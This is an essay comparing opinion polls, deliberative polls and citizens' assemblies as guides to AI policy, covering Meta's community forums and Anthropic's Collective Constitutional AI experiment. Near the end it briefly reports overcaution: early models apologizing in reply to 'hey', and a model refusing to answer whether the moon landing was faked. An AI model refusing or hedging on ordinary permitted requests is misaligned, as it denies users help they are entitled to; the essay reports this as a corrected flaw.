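# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as an alternative to opinion polls in AI policy

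## What opinion polls measure and what deliberation is meant to add

An opinion poll estimates what a population thinks by asking a sample of it the same questions. The usual kind is a snapshot poll, which records people's answers at one moment, without giving them information or discussion first. An informed survey gives each respondent a briefing and arguments for and against before asking the questions, but involves no discussion. In a deliberative poll, the members of a sample answer the same questionnaire before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. A citizens' assembly is a group that organizers choose by lottery to resemble the population, and its members learn, deliberate and agree on written recommendations. All but the snapshot poll aim at considered opinion, which is what a person thinks after hearing the main facts and the arguments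 on each side.

Political scientists have long disputed whether considered opinion should count for more than everyday opinion. AI has made the dispute practical, because everyday opinion on regulating AI is so lopsided.

### Snapshot polls on AI regulation in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a typical opinion poll. In June and July 2026 the center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,320 US adults whether the government had done "too little, too much, or about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence". Sixty-eight percent answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) answered "too little".

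More specific proposals get at least as much support. In February 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults about AI programs that make decisions with large effects on people, such as hiring or insurance claims. Respondents could favor or oppose the proposal "For new AI programs, require they first pass a government-designed test" (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground in the Battleground?*, 2026). *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports that 78% were in favor. In September, 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

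### The case against relying on them

The strongest evidence against taking such numbers at face value comes from research on policy questions unrelated to AI. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips.

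Ordinary changes of mind could not explain this, because people's answers from four years earlier predicted their final answers as well as their most recent ones did. If people had been moving from one real opinion to another, the recent answers should have predicted better. The pattern fits a model in which some people hold fixed opinions and the rest answer at random. The model fitted a question about government and private enterprise almost perfectly, and the other questions less well. Taken literally, it implies that only about 30% of people held a real opinion on the typical question, since half of the other 70% would match their earlier answer by chance. Converse also considered whether the questions were bad, but people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same wording. This suggests that the unstable answers came mostly from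 people who had no opinion. Such answers are still called non-attitudes.

James Fishkin retells a cruder demonstration in *Nation in a Room*. George Bishop, a researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, and they offered opinions on it.

Opinion on AI looks firmer than that, though the evidence is thin. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of its respondents twice, four months apart. Their two answers on AI's likely impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect consistency). The correlation was 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month, a factual question about their own lives. The center gives no such figure for the question on regulation, and four months is a much easier test than two years. People may also firmly want more regulation without having firm views on its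 design. Only 1% were unsure whether government had done enough, but 33% were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead.

The standard explanation for shallow opinions is that even intelligent, diligent people have little incentive to study policy questions. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance in the 1950s. One person's vote or survey answer is one among millions, so studying a question takes time and changes almost nothing. The explanation applies fairly strongly to AI regulation, where the options (licensing, audits, liability, treaties) are technical and mostly new.

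Question wording can easily shift shallow opinions. In the Maryland survey, 77% of adults and 78% of Republicans favored working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Three months later, a Fox News poll asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other nations and acting independently. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 51% chose coordination and 49% independence, with six in ten Republicans choosing independence. One survey covered all adults and the other registered voters, but that can hardly account for a gap of 26 points. People can like both a treaty and independence, and a favor-or-oppose question doesn't make them choose.

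The same goes for the drawbacks of regulation, which most questions about it do not mention. When the Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, lightly regulated companies or strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead in AI, the split was 43% to 33%, with 23% unsure. Mentioning a drawback does not always divide opinion this way. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favor of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Perhaps many respondents did not regard slower development as a drawback.

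A better way to force trade-offs is to make people choose between whole policy packages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. People therefore still prioritized safety when forced to choose, but much of the apparent consensus on how to pursue it disappeared.

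### Fishkin's claim and its parts

Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to address these problems. Organizers first run an ordinary survey on a random sample. They then invite the respondents to a weekend of discussion, pay their travel and an honorarium, and send them briefing material vetted by representatives of the competing interests. The material for a poll on whether Australia should become a republic went through 19 drafts. Participants alternate between moderated groups of about 15 and sessions where they question experts and policymakers, then fill in the original questionnaire again. Fishkin claims that the results show "what the public would think under good deliberative conditions" and that lawmakers should heed them. This combines several propositions, each of which needs its own evidence.

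People's opinions change when they deliberate, and this is the easiest effect of deliberation to check. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) reports statistically significant net change on well over half of the policy questions in the polls analyzed by then. In eight deliberative polls for Texas electricity companies, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. To rule out the effect of outside news, a good study also includes a control group that answers the same before-and-after surveys without deliberating.

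It is harder to show that people change their opinions because of reasons, since they might instead be following the most vocal participants or a slanted briefing. Fishkin and Luskin point out that the participants who ended up knowing the most accounted for a disproportionate part of the change, and that age, education and similar traits barely predicted who moved. They also looked for an effect that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned of, in which discussion pushes a group further toward what its majority already thought. About half of the groups moved that way. These findings are decent evidence against simple herding but weaker evidence against the influence of a slanted briefing, because the people who learn the most from a briefing would also absorb the most of its slant.

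The third proposition is that the people who turn up still resemble the public. Researchers can check this by using the first survey to compare those who came with those who stayed home. In the early polls, participants were older, better educated and more interested in the topic, but not by much. Researchers need to repeat this check for each new event.

No survey can establish the last proposition, that the result is a better guide to policy. Fishkin argues for it with the example of foreign aid. Before a 2003 deliberative poll, only 19% of Americans in the sample knew that aid made up 1% of the federal budget or less, and a majority wanted to cut it. Afterward, 64% knew, and a majority wanted to increase it. A representative who follows the first majority is acting on a mistake about how much the country spends on aid. The argument is strong where opinion depends on an error that can be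 checked. It is less clear what to do when people have the facts roughly right but disagree about how much risk to accept, as they do in a good part of the debate over AI.

### What each instrument can estimate

Sample size limits how precisely both polls and deliberative groups can estimate public opinion. For a simple random sample of n people and a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 0.98/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 7 for 202 (a small deliberative poll) and 15 for 40 (a modest-sized assembly). If 24 members of a 40-person assembly back a proposal, the 60% result is compatible with a public that is evenly divided or one that is three-quarters in favor.

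Real poll samples are not simple random samples. The formula for simple random samples gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for Annenberg's 1,320 respondents, but the center reports 3.5 because it had to weight the answers to match the population. Refusals and self-selection add errors that no formula accounts for.

A snapshot poll can estimate the current spread of answers fairly precisely, and the trend if the pollster repeats it. An informed survey can do the same for the answers people give just after reading a briefing. A deliberative poll estimates percentages less precisely, but it measures change well because the same people answer twice, which removes much of the chance variation between samples. It measures the effect of the whole process, so organizers need a further comparison to find out how much reading and talking each contributed. An assembly is poorly suited to estimating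 percentages, however carefully the organizers draw its members. It produces worked-out proposals with reasons attached, which a questionnaire cannot do.

### Information without discussion

The Program for Public Consultation's informed surveys on AI come close to isolating the effect of information. Its 2025 survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, gave 1,202 adults a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes. One proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before companies, banks or agencies could use them for decisions that significantly affect people. Respondents read what the tests would cover, then read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides.

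In the survey reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents judged arguments for and against a proposal for government testing of AI. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material. One argument in favor compared AI to new drugs, which government tests before anyone can sell them, and 83% found it convincing. The reply that so much caution would raise costs and hurt innovation convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both arguments convincing. The strongest argument against, which convinced 69%, was that federal officials could write their own political bias into the tests. After considering the arguments, 79% favored the proposal: 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. Support in a similar 2024 survey was 81%.

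Six months later the same organization, using the same suppliers of respondents, asked about much the same proposals with no briefing and no arguments.

| Proposal | Informed survey, 2025 | Snapshot poll, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test new AI programs before use | 79% | 78% |
| Audit AI programs already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
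| Treaty against weapons that fire without human command | 74% | 79% |

The margin of error on each difference is about 4 points, and only the differences on deepfake labels and the weapons treaty exceed it. Support for both was lower among people who had read the arguments, but the wording of both questions had also changed. For instance, the 2025 treaty included a UN inspection agency, and the 2026 one did not.

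On this evidence, twenty minutes of balanced information barely moves opinion on AI regulation, but there are reasons for caution. The Program chose its 2026 questions because earlier surveys had found agreement between the parties on them, so proposals that lose support under scrutiny were unlikely to be included. Both samples came from online panels that people volunteer to join, with response rates below 8%. The Program also did not randomly assign people to read or skip the briefing, which would have settled whether the briefing changes opinion. Still, the table is evidence against the claim that support for AI regulation is a product of ignorance.

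### The defense of polls

One defense of polls is that people who know little about a policy can use simple cues, such as who supports it or what it resembles, to arrive near the position they would hold if they knew more. Deliberation should then change their opinions little. Fishkin and Luskin list this among the main objections to their method, and one of their results fits it. A deliberative poll in Denmark on adopting the euro produced no appreciable change, presumably because six earlier referendums on Europe had already informed the public.

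Non-attitudes also distort a lopsided result less than one might expect. Suppose people without an opinion split evenly among Annenberg's three answers. Only 8% chose "too much", so at most about 24% of the sample guessed, and removing that many would raise the "too little" share to about 80%. The assumption may be wrong, however, because "too little" could be the easy answer to give about anything that sounds alarming.

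Polls also have practical advantages. In the summer of 2026 the Program for Public Consultation polled 19,564 people across 11 states and 28 congressional districts, with at least 400 in each. Nobody could afford to hold 39 deliberative weekends instead. Polls also measure what actual voters think. A legislator who acts on considered opinion will face an electorate that did not attend the weekend and may still hold views the participants gave up. Fishkin replies that a well-publicized deliberative poll gives politicians cover to do what informed constituents would want, but that works only if the public hears about the event and trusts it.

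Repeating a poll matters most when opinion is changing, and some opinions on AI have changed fast. The Napolitan News Service has asked registered voters several times whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad. By March 2026, 39% gave each answer. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled, from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's surveys. Demand for regulation has been much steadier. The share answering "too little" in Annenberg's surveys went from 65% to 68% over the same period, a change within the margin of error.

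A single deliberation starts from public opinion at the time it is held. A perfect sample recruited in July 2025 would have started out favorable toward AI, while one recruited eight months later would have started out evenly split. A control group does not correct for this, because it covers only the weeks between the questionnaires given before and after deliberation. The Meta Community Forum, a deliberative poll on chatbots that Facebook's owner sponsored, took place in 2023, before this shift, so its percentages describe the public of that year. Finding out whether deliberation would move opinion in the same direction today would require running the exercise again, or at least putting its opening questions to a fresh sample to see how far the starting point has moved.

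## Deliberative polls on AI and how far opinions moved

The Meta Community Forum of October 2023 is the best-documented deliberative poll on AI. Meta organized it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. Separate samples of people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed which principles should guide how AI chatbots interact with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) contains the full results.

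### How the 2023 forum worked

The polling firm YouGov first interviewed 16,344 members of its volunteer online panels. They rated the proposals, and 5,476 said they would like to take part in online discussions. The organizers then randomly assigned 3,974 of these volunteers to the forum and 1,502 to a control group. Because the control group had also volunteered to deliberate, it is a better comparison than ordinary poll respondents.

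Those invited received a briefing, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. On the weekend of October 28 and 29, they alternated between small-group video discussions and sessions where experts answered the groups' questions.

Software moderated the small groups. According to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, it runs a visible queue of speakers, prompts people who have been quiet, and displays the vetted arguments for the proposal under discussion. It does not correct false statements, a rule that Stanford's human moderators also follow. Speakers get up to 45 seconds at a time, and the group can vote to move on. At the end, the group drafts and ranks questions for the experts. The schedule allowed 3.8 hours for the small groups, but by Gelauff and colleagues' figures the average participant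 spent only about two hours in them.

Replacing human moderators in this way probably did little harm. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with the software. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings.

1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group completed the second survey. Most questions used a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table groups the answers to four of these questions.

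| Proposal | In favor, before and after | Opposed, before and after | Don't know, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past chats without telling the user (US) | 44% → 34% | 36% → 52% | 10% → 4% |
| Make chatbots humanlike (Spain) | 38% → 54% | 41% → 33% | 7% → 1% |
| Keep chatbots meant for information predictable (Germany) | 63% → 75% | 10% → 10% | 14% → 3% |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance (US) | 68% → 73% | 13% → 13% | 10% → 6% |

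In the German forum, support rose by 12 points while "don't know" fell by 11 and opposition hardly moved, so the forum seems mainly to have helped undecided people form an opinion rather than changed the minds of people who already had one. American views on romance barely changed after participants heard the counterarguments, with an average rating of 7.50 before and 7.55 after.

Participants' knowledge of AI improved modestly. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to present made-up information as fact) rose from 34% to 50%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models train on rose from 20% to 24%. Participants' opinions were considered in that they had heard the arguments, but many still lacked basic facts about the technology.

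### How much of the change deliberation caused

Outside news can change people's answers, and so can the first questionnaire, by making them think about the subject. Difference in differences removes both influences by subtracting the change in the control group from the change among participants.

American participants' average support for using past chats without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 (the figures are rounded). The control group's average also fell, by 0.37 points, from 5.14 to 4.77, so the net effect is a drop of about 0.60 points. More than a third of the participants' drop would have happened anyway, assuming they would otherwise have moved as the controls did. That assumption is reasonable because the two groups started almost level.

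Chang and colleagues calculate a net effect for 36 items in each of the four countries. Seven effects were statistically significant in Brazil, eight in Germany, 11 in Spain and four in the United States, for a total of 30 out of 144. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold. Deliberation evidently changed some opinions, but there is no clear evidence that it changed most of them. Small changes could have gone undetected, since no net effect below 0.43 points on the 0-to-10 questions reached significance.

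Some of the 30 net effects are doubtful. Random assignment should produce two groups with similar opinions at the start, with perhaps two of 36 items differing significantly by chance. In Germany, 13 differed. Five of the eight German net effects are on those items, and in all five the initial gap between participants and controls narrowed. This could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low first measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Three of the four American effects also narrowed an initial gap. For instance, support for using past chats, if users know about it and can delete them, rose from 6.98 to 7.50 among participants, but the controls stayed at 7.49 throughout.

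The result on secret use of past chats does not have this problem, and it is the forum's most convincing evidence that deliberation changed minds. In the United States and Spain, the two groups held similar views at the start but differed by the end. The net effect was negative in all four countries and significant in all but Germany.

### Who took part

Only 39% of the people invited to the forum finished, against 74% of the control group, because the forum took a weekend and a survey takes minutes. This gap undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. If busy or less interested people dropped out of one group and stayed in the other, the groups no longer match. The organizers can't check this by comparing everyone they invited, whether or not they attended, with everyone in the control group, because they sent the second survey only to those who came.

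One solution is to have both groups deliberate on different topics, so that each serves as the control group for the other. Everyone in the comparison has then attended a deliberation, so differences in willingness to attend no longer matter. Gelauff and colleagues report that Arnesen and colleagues used this design in a 2024 study.

A control group also cannot show that the participants resemble the public. The 1,545 people who finished were 9.4% of those YouGov first interviewed, who were already volunteers. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, sex and education and say the results generalize to each country's population. But around 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high for October 2023, when ChatGPT was 11 months old. Weighting by age or education would not fully correct for an unusual interest in technology. A more useful check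 would compare the finishers' first answers with those of the nearly 11,000 people who had no interest in taking part.

### Whether discussion drives people to extremes

Sunstein's warning that discussion pushes groups further toward their majority's view applies mainly to like-minded people. They mostly hear arguments for the view they already hold, and those who want the others' approval adjust their views to fit in. Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll removes these conditions. Organizers mix people at random, present both sides' arguments, ask for no group decision, and collect final opinions in a private questionnaire.

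The wider evidence on whether deliberation increases polarization is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers that split about evenly between those finding more polarization after deliberation and those finding less. Its own analysis of the 2023 forum covers 44 questions. The spread of answers narrowed on 40 of them among participants and on 43 in the control group, so this count gives Fishkin's view little support, although the typical reduction was somewhat larger among participants (9.3% against 5.8%). In an earlier Meta forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, participants' answers became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions, compared with only two for the control group.

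The spread is also an imperfect test of Sunstein's claim, because a group that moves toward an extreme together becomes less spread out. The averages are a more direct test, and they are less favorable to Fishkin. Americans rated 35 proposals from 0 to 10 in 2023. The participants' average moved further in the direction it already leaned on 27 of them, compared with 16 for the control group. Sunstein would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if the majority had the better arguments. Many of the movements were tiny, and national averages can conceal what happened in individual groups. The clearest counterexample is again the secret use of past chats, where the average started slightly above the midpoint and ended well below it.

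Goyal and colleagues offer better evidence against simple conformity. If everyone just drifts toward the majority, people should keep their order, so that whoever was most supportive before deliberation is still most supportive afterward. On the typical question, two randomly chosen members of the control group kept their order about 69% of the time, and two participants did so about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Deliberation therefore reshuffled people slightly more than answering twice did. The control group's figure also suggests that many opinions about chatbots were nearly as unsettled as those Converse studied.

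### Information or discussion

The 2023 forum cannot separate the effect of the briefing on participants' opinions from the effect of the discussion, because the control group received neither. Direct experience was a third influence, as the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys.

Goyal and colleagues found signs that discussion affects opinions in a 2021 deliberation on political and climate reforms, with 617 participants from American colleges. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements as opposing, neutral or supportive. Where the average statement was one step more supportive on this scale, participants' opinions shifted about 1.6 points more in favor on a 0-to-10 scale. Even people who had not spoken on the topic shifted by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers supported their views with examples or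 anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

Every room had the same briefing, so the briefing alone cannot easily explain why opinions moved differently from room to room. But it is uncertain whether the discussion caused these shifts, because the reading may have already persuaded participants, who then spoke accordingly.

A second control group that gets the briefing but does not deliberate would help to separate the effect of the briefing from that of deliberation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes a poll in which the lab used this design outside AI, with one control group that received the video briefing and another that did not. For AI, the closest test of information alone is the informed surveys, in which a briefing appeared to change little. However, the surveys covered regulation and the forum covered chatbot design, so they are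 only loosely comparable.

### A deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law

Most of the 2023 proposals concerned product decisions, such as whether a chatbot may tell offensive jokes, and are of little use to legislators considering licensing, liability or safety testing. A poll in October 2025 came closer to legislation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, with control groups of 273 and 67. The act dealt with algorithms that make or inform decisions about people. Participants discussed their use in jobs, healthcare and housing, along with consumers' rights and the duties of the companies that build or use them.

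The Colorado sample was too small to show much about that state. Its margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a share near 50%. If answers varied as much as in the 2023 forum, a net effect would have to be about one point on a 0-to-10 scale to be statistically significant. Only two of the 144 effects in that forum were that large. The national sample could detect effects of roughly 0.6 points.

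In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly repealed and re-enacted the law through *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* describes a shift from preventing algorithmic discrimination toward transparency, with fewer systems covered. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that companies no longer have a separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, because the new act relies on existing discrimination law. Companies that use these systems also no longer have to adopt a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, still objects to the narrower version.

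Considered opinion on the old duties went partly out of date as guidance on Colorado's law within a year. It could still interest other states, most of which have introduced AI bills.

### The later company forums

Meta held another forum in October 2024 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed how agents should personalize what they do and interact with people.

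Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, which had 503 participants from India and the United States. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, a release from the center that houses the lab, reports that participants favored AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to such uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing.

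A separate Meta forum that month covered AI wearables such as smart glasses, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published the results in June 2026. Among 319 American participants, support for letting users control what the glasses capture rose from 73% to 86%, and support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%. But only 39% wanted governments to decide how people may use the glasses in public, while 68% wanted people to decide for themselves, guided by social norms. Americans' general demand for AI regulation evidently does not extend to every product. Indian participants slightly preferred government rules in public spaces, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. The forum had a control group, but the lab does not report net effects, so it is unknown how much of the American change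 came from deliberation.

Company sponsorship is a reasonable worry about all these events. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, and several of its proposals described the use of personal data as a way "to offer the best user experience". The lab also has an interest, because Deliberative Polling is Fishkin's registered trademark and the fees support the lab's work. Outside review of the briefings offers some protection, as does publishing unwelcome results, such as the opposition to secret use of past chats. The greater risk is probably in the choice of questions, because a company can accept every answer about how a chatbot should behave without ever asking whether it should be allowed to release one.

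One result deserves particular caution for this reason. The share of participants who told the lab that AI had positive effects on their lives rose in all ten national samples from the 2023, 2024 and wearables forums, by between 1 and 12 points. People may come to like AI more as they learn about it and try it, but the briefings may also have favored AI, or taking part in a company's event may have made people more generous. The published figures for this question include no control group. In the wearables forum, one participant in five agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions".

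Deliberation did not offset the general decline in opinion, either. In the United States, 50% of participants saw positive effects before the 2023 forum and 54% did afterward. In 2025 the figures were 38% and 47%, so participants were less positive after deliberating in 2025 than those in 2023 had been beforehand.

There is little public evidence that the companies changed anything in response. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarizes the findings and calls public consultation an important step, but names no resulting product decision. In Stanford CDDRL's release, Cohere's chief AI officer says the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which affirms existing policy. The Stanford lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a broader agenda.

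## Turning public statements into rules for AI models

In the company forums, participants judged proposals that the organizers had written, and the companies decided in private what to do with the answers. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, gave the public a more direct role. About 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

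The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's existing method for training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a model constitution. For each prompt in a large set, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. A second model learns from these choices to score responses, and training then rewards the chatbot for responses that score well. Because the principles are in ordinary English, people with no technical training can write them.

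### From statements to a model constitution

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, people had submitted confused and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having discussed generative AI in the past month, so the sample probably represented people who followed AI, not Americans in general.

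Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The organizers supplied 21 seed statements to show the format, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. Most of the criteria were routine, such as those excluding duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks. Moderators also removed statements that they thought training could not implement, or that were about the product's capabilities rather than its values. This excluded some real policy views, including "The AI should report illegal activity" and a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records.

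### How Polis scores agreement

Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike end up close together, and then divides them into clusters. The Americans fell into two such opinion groups. The organizers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. For each group, Polis calculates

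(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results together. The fraction estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme scores when there are few votes, so a single "agree" counts as 2/3 instead of certainty.

Suppose that one group has 700 members, the other has 300, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 700 | Agree, group of 300 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
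|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 69% | 631/702 × 61/302 = 0.18 |
| Y | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 456/702 × 181/302 = 0.39 |

An opinion poll would rank X first. Polis ranks Y first, because most of the smaller group rejects X.

The staff kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements, to match the number of distinct ideas they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score among them was 0.723. With two groups, that is equivalent to about 85% agreement in each. Every statement kept had the agreement of at least about 72% of both groups.

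*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right. The score protects a minority that votes together often enough to form its own group, but not one scattered across the groups. If 10% of each group opposed a principle and everyone else agreed, the principle would score about 0.81 and pass comfortably, even if that 10% were the people it affected most.

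The cutoff was also less precise than it looks. Most participants voted on only a fraction of the 275 statements, so the average statement received at most about 139 votes. For a share near 85%, that gives a margin of error of about 6 points, and a larger one within each group. Some statements near the cutoff must have passed or failed by chance.

Requiring broad agreement also excludes the hardest questions. The principles included neither a statement that put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights nor one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues concluded from the votes that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave, but few people will object to a statement like "AI should be respectful". As with the polls on regulation, agreement on general aims is weak evidence of what people would give up to achieve them. The staff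 did not rank the principles, so the model had to resolve any conflicts between them.

### The public constitution and the model trained on it

Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the grader model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished list shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's list. It put more emphasis on objectivity, such as giving balanced information that reflects all sides, and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behavior to encourage, while Anthropic's list more often described behavior to avoid.

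Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues call them the Public and Standard models.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

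The last two rows are Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The harmlessness gap is barely statistically significant. It probably favors the Standard model, but Huang and colleagues label that score inconsistently. Either way, using the public's principles reduced the model's ability and helpfulness little, if at all.

The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the Public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. It was especially large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But with only one model per constitution, some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

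Another test compared the models' answers to opinion survey questions with Americans' answers. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the principles on impartiality. If so, following the public's rules made the model's answers less like the public's. People may reasonably want a chatbot to stay out of arguments they take part in themselves, so this result is not a failure.

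None of these tests directly measured whether the Public model followed its constitution. The staff found suggestive examples, but they had written some of the prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, the Public model explained the scientific consensus at length, while the Standard model refused to answer. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating model constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model with a constitution follows a particular principle.

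Staff decisions during training also mattered. Both models learned from the same collection of prompts, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake" because some public principles may have been irrelevant to all of them. Early versions were trained so heavily to be harmless that they answered "hey" with an apology. The staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. The weighting mattered much more than they had expected, and the participants had no say in it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the result a success, and it did show that a company can train a working model on the public's principles.

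### Whether voting on statements is deliberation

Anthropic calls the exercise "an online deliberation process", but participants had no briefing and no experts to question. They could vote on one another's statements but could not reply or ask for an explanation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants deliberate might produce a more reflective result.

The process resembles a snapshot poll in which the respondents write most of the questions, so the votes don't measure considered opinion. Reading other people's statements may have changed some minds, but nobody can tell, because participants did not answer the same questions before and after.

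Letting respondents write the questions is still an improvement on a company's questionnaire, because the Polis participants could raise subjects that Anthropic's staff had neglected, such as disability. Another advantage is that nobody can dominate a discussion, since participants can't reply to each other. Polis could be a good way to set the agenda for a deliberative poll, which would then test whether the popular statements stay popular after people hear counterarguments.

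### What Anthropic adopted

Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, rather than the whole public constitution, to the constitution for Claude 3, its main models from March 2024, according to its paper *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). The principle told Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023, before the vote. This is a small change given that about half the concepts in the public constitution were new, but the influence of public input is rarely so easy to trace.

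In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and mentions no public vote. The new format may make public input harder to use, because it is less obvious where a popular statement belongs in an extended argument about how to weigh values against each other than in a list of separate principles.

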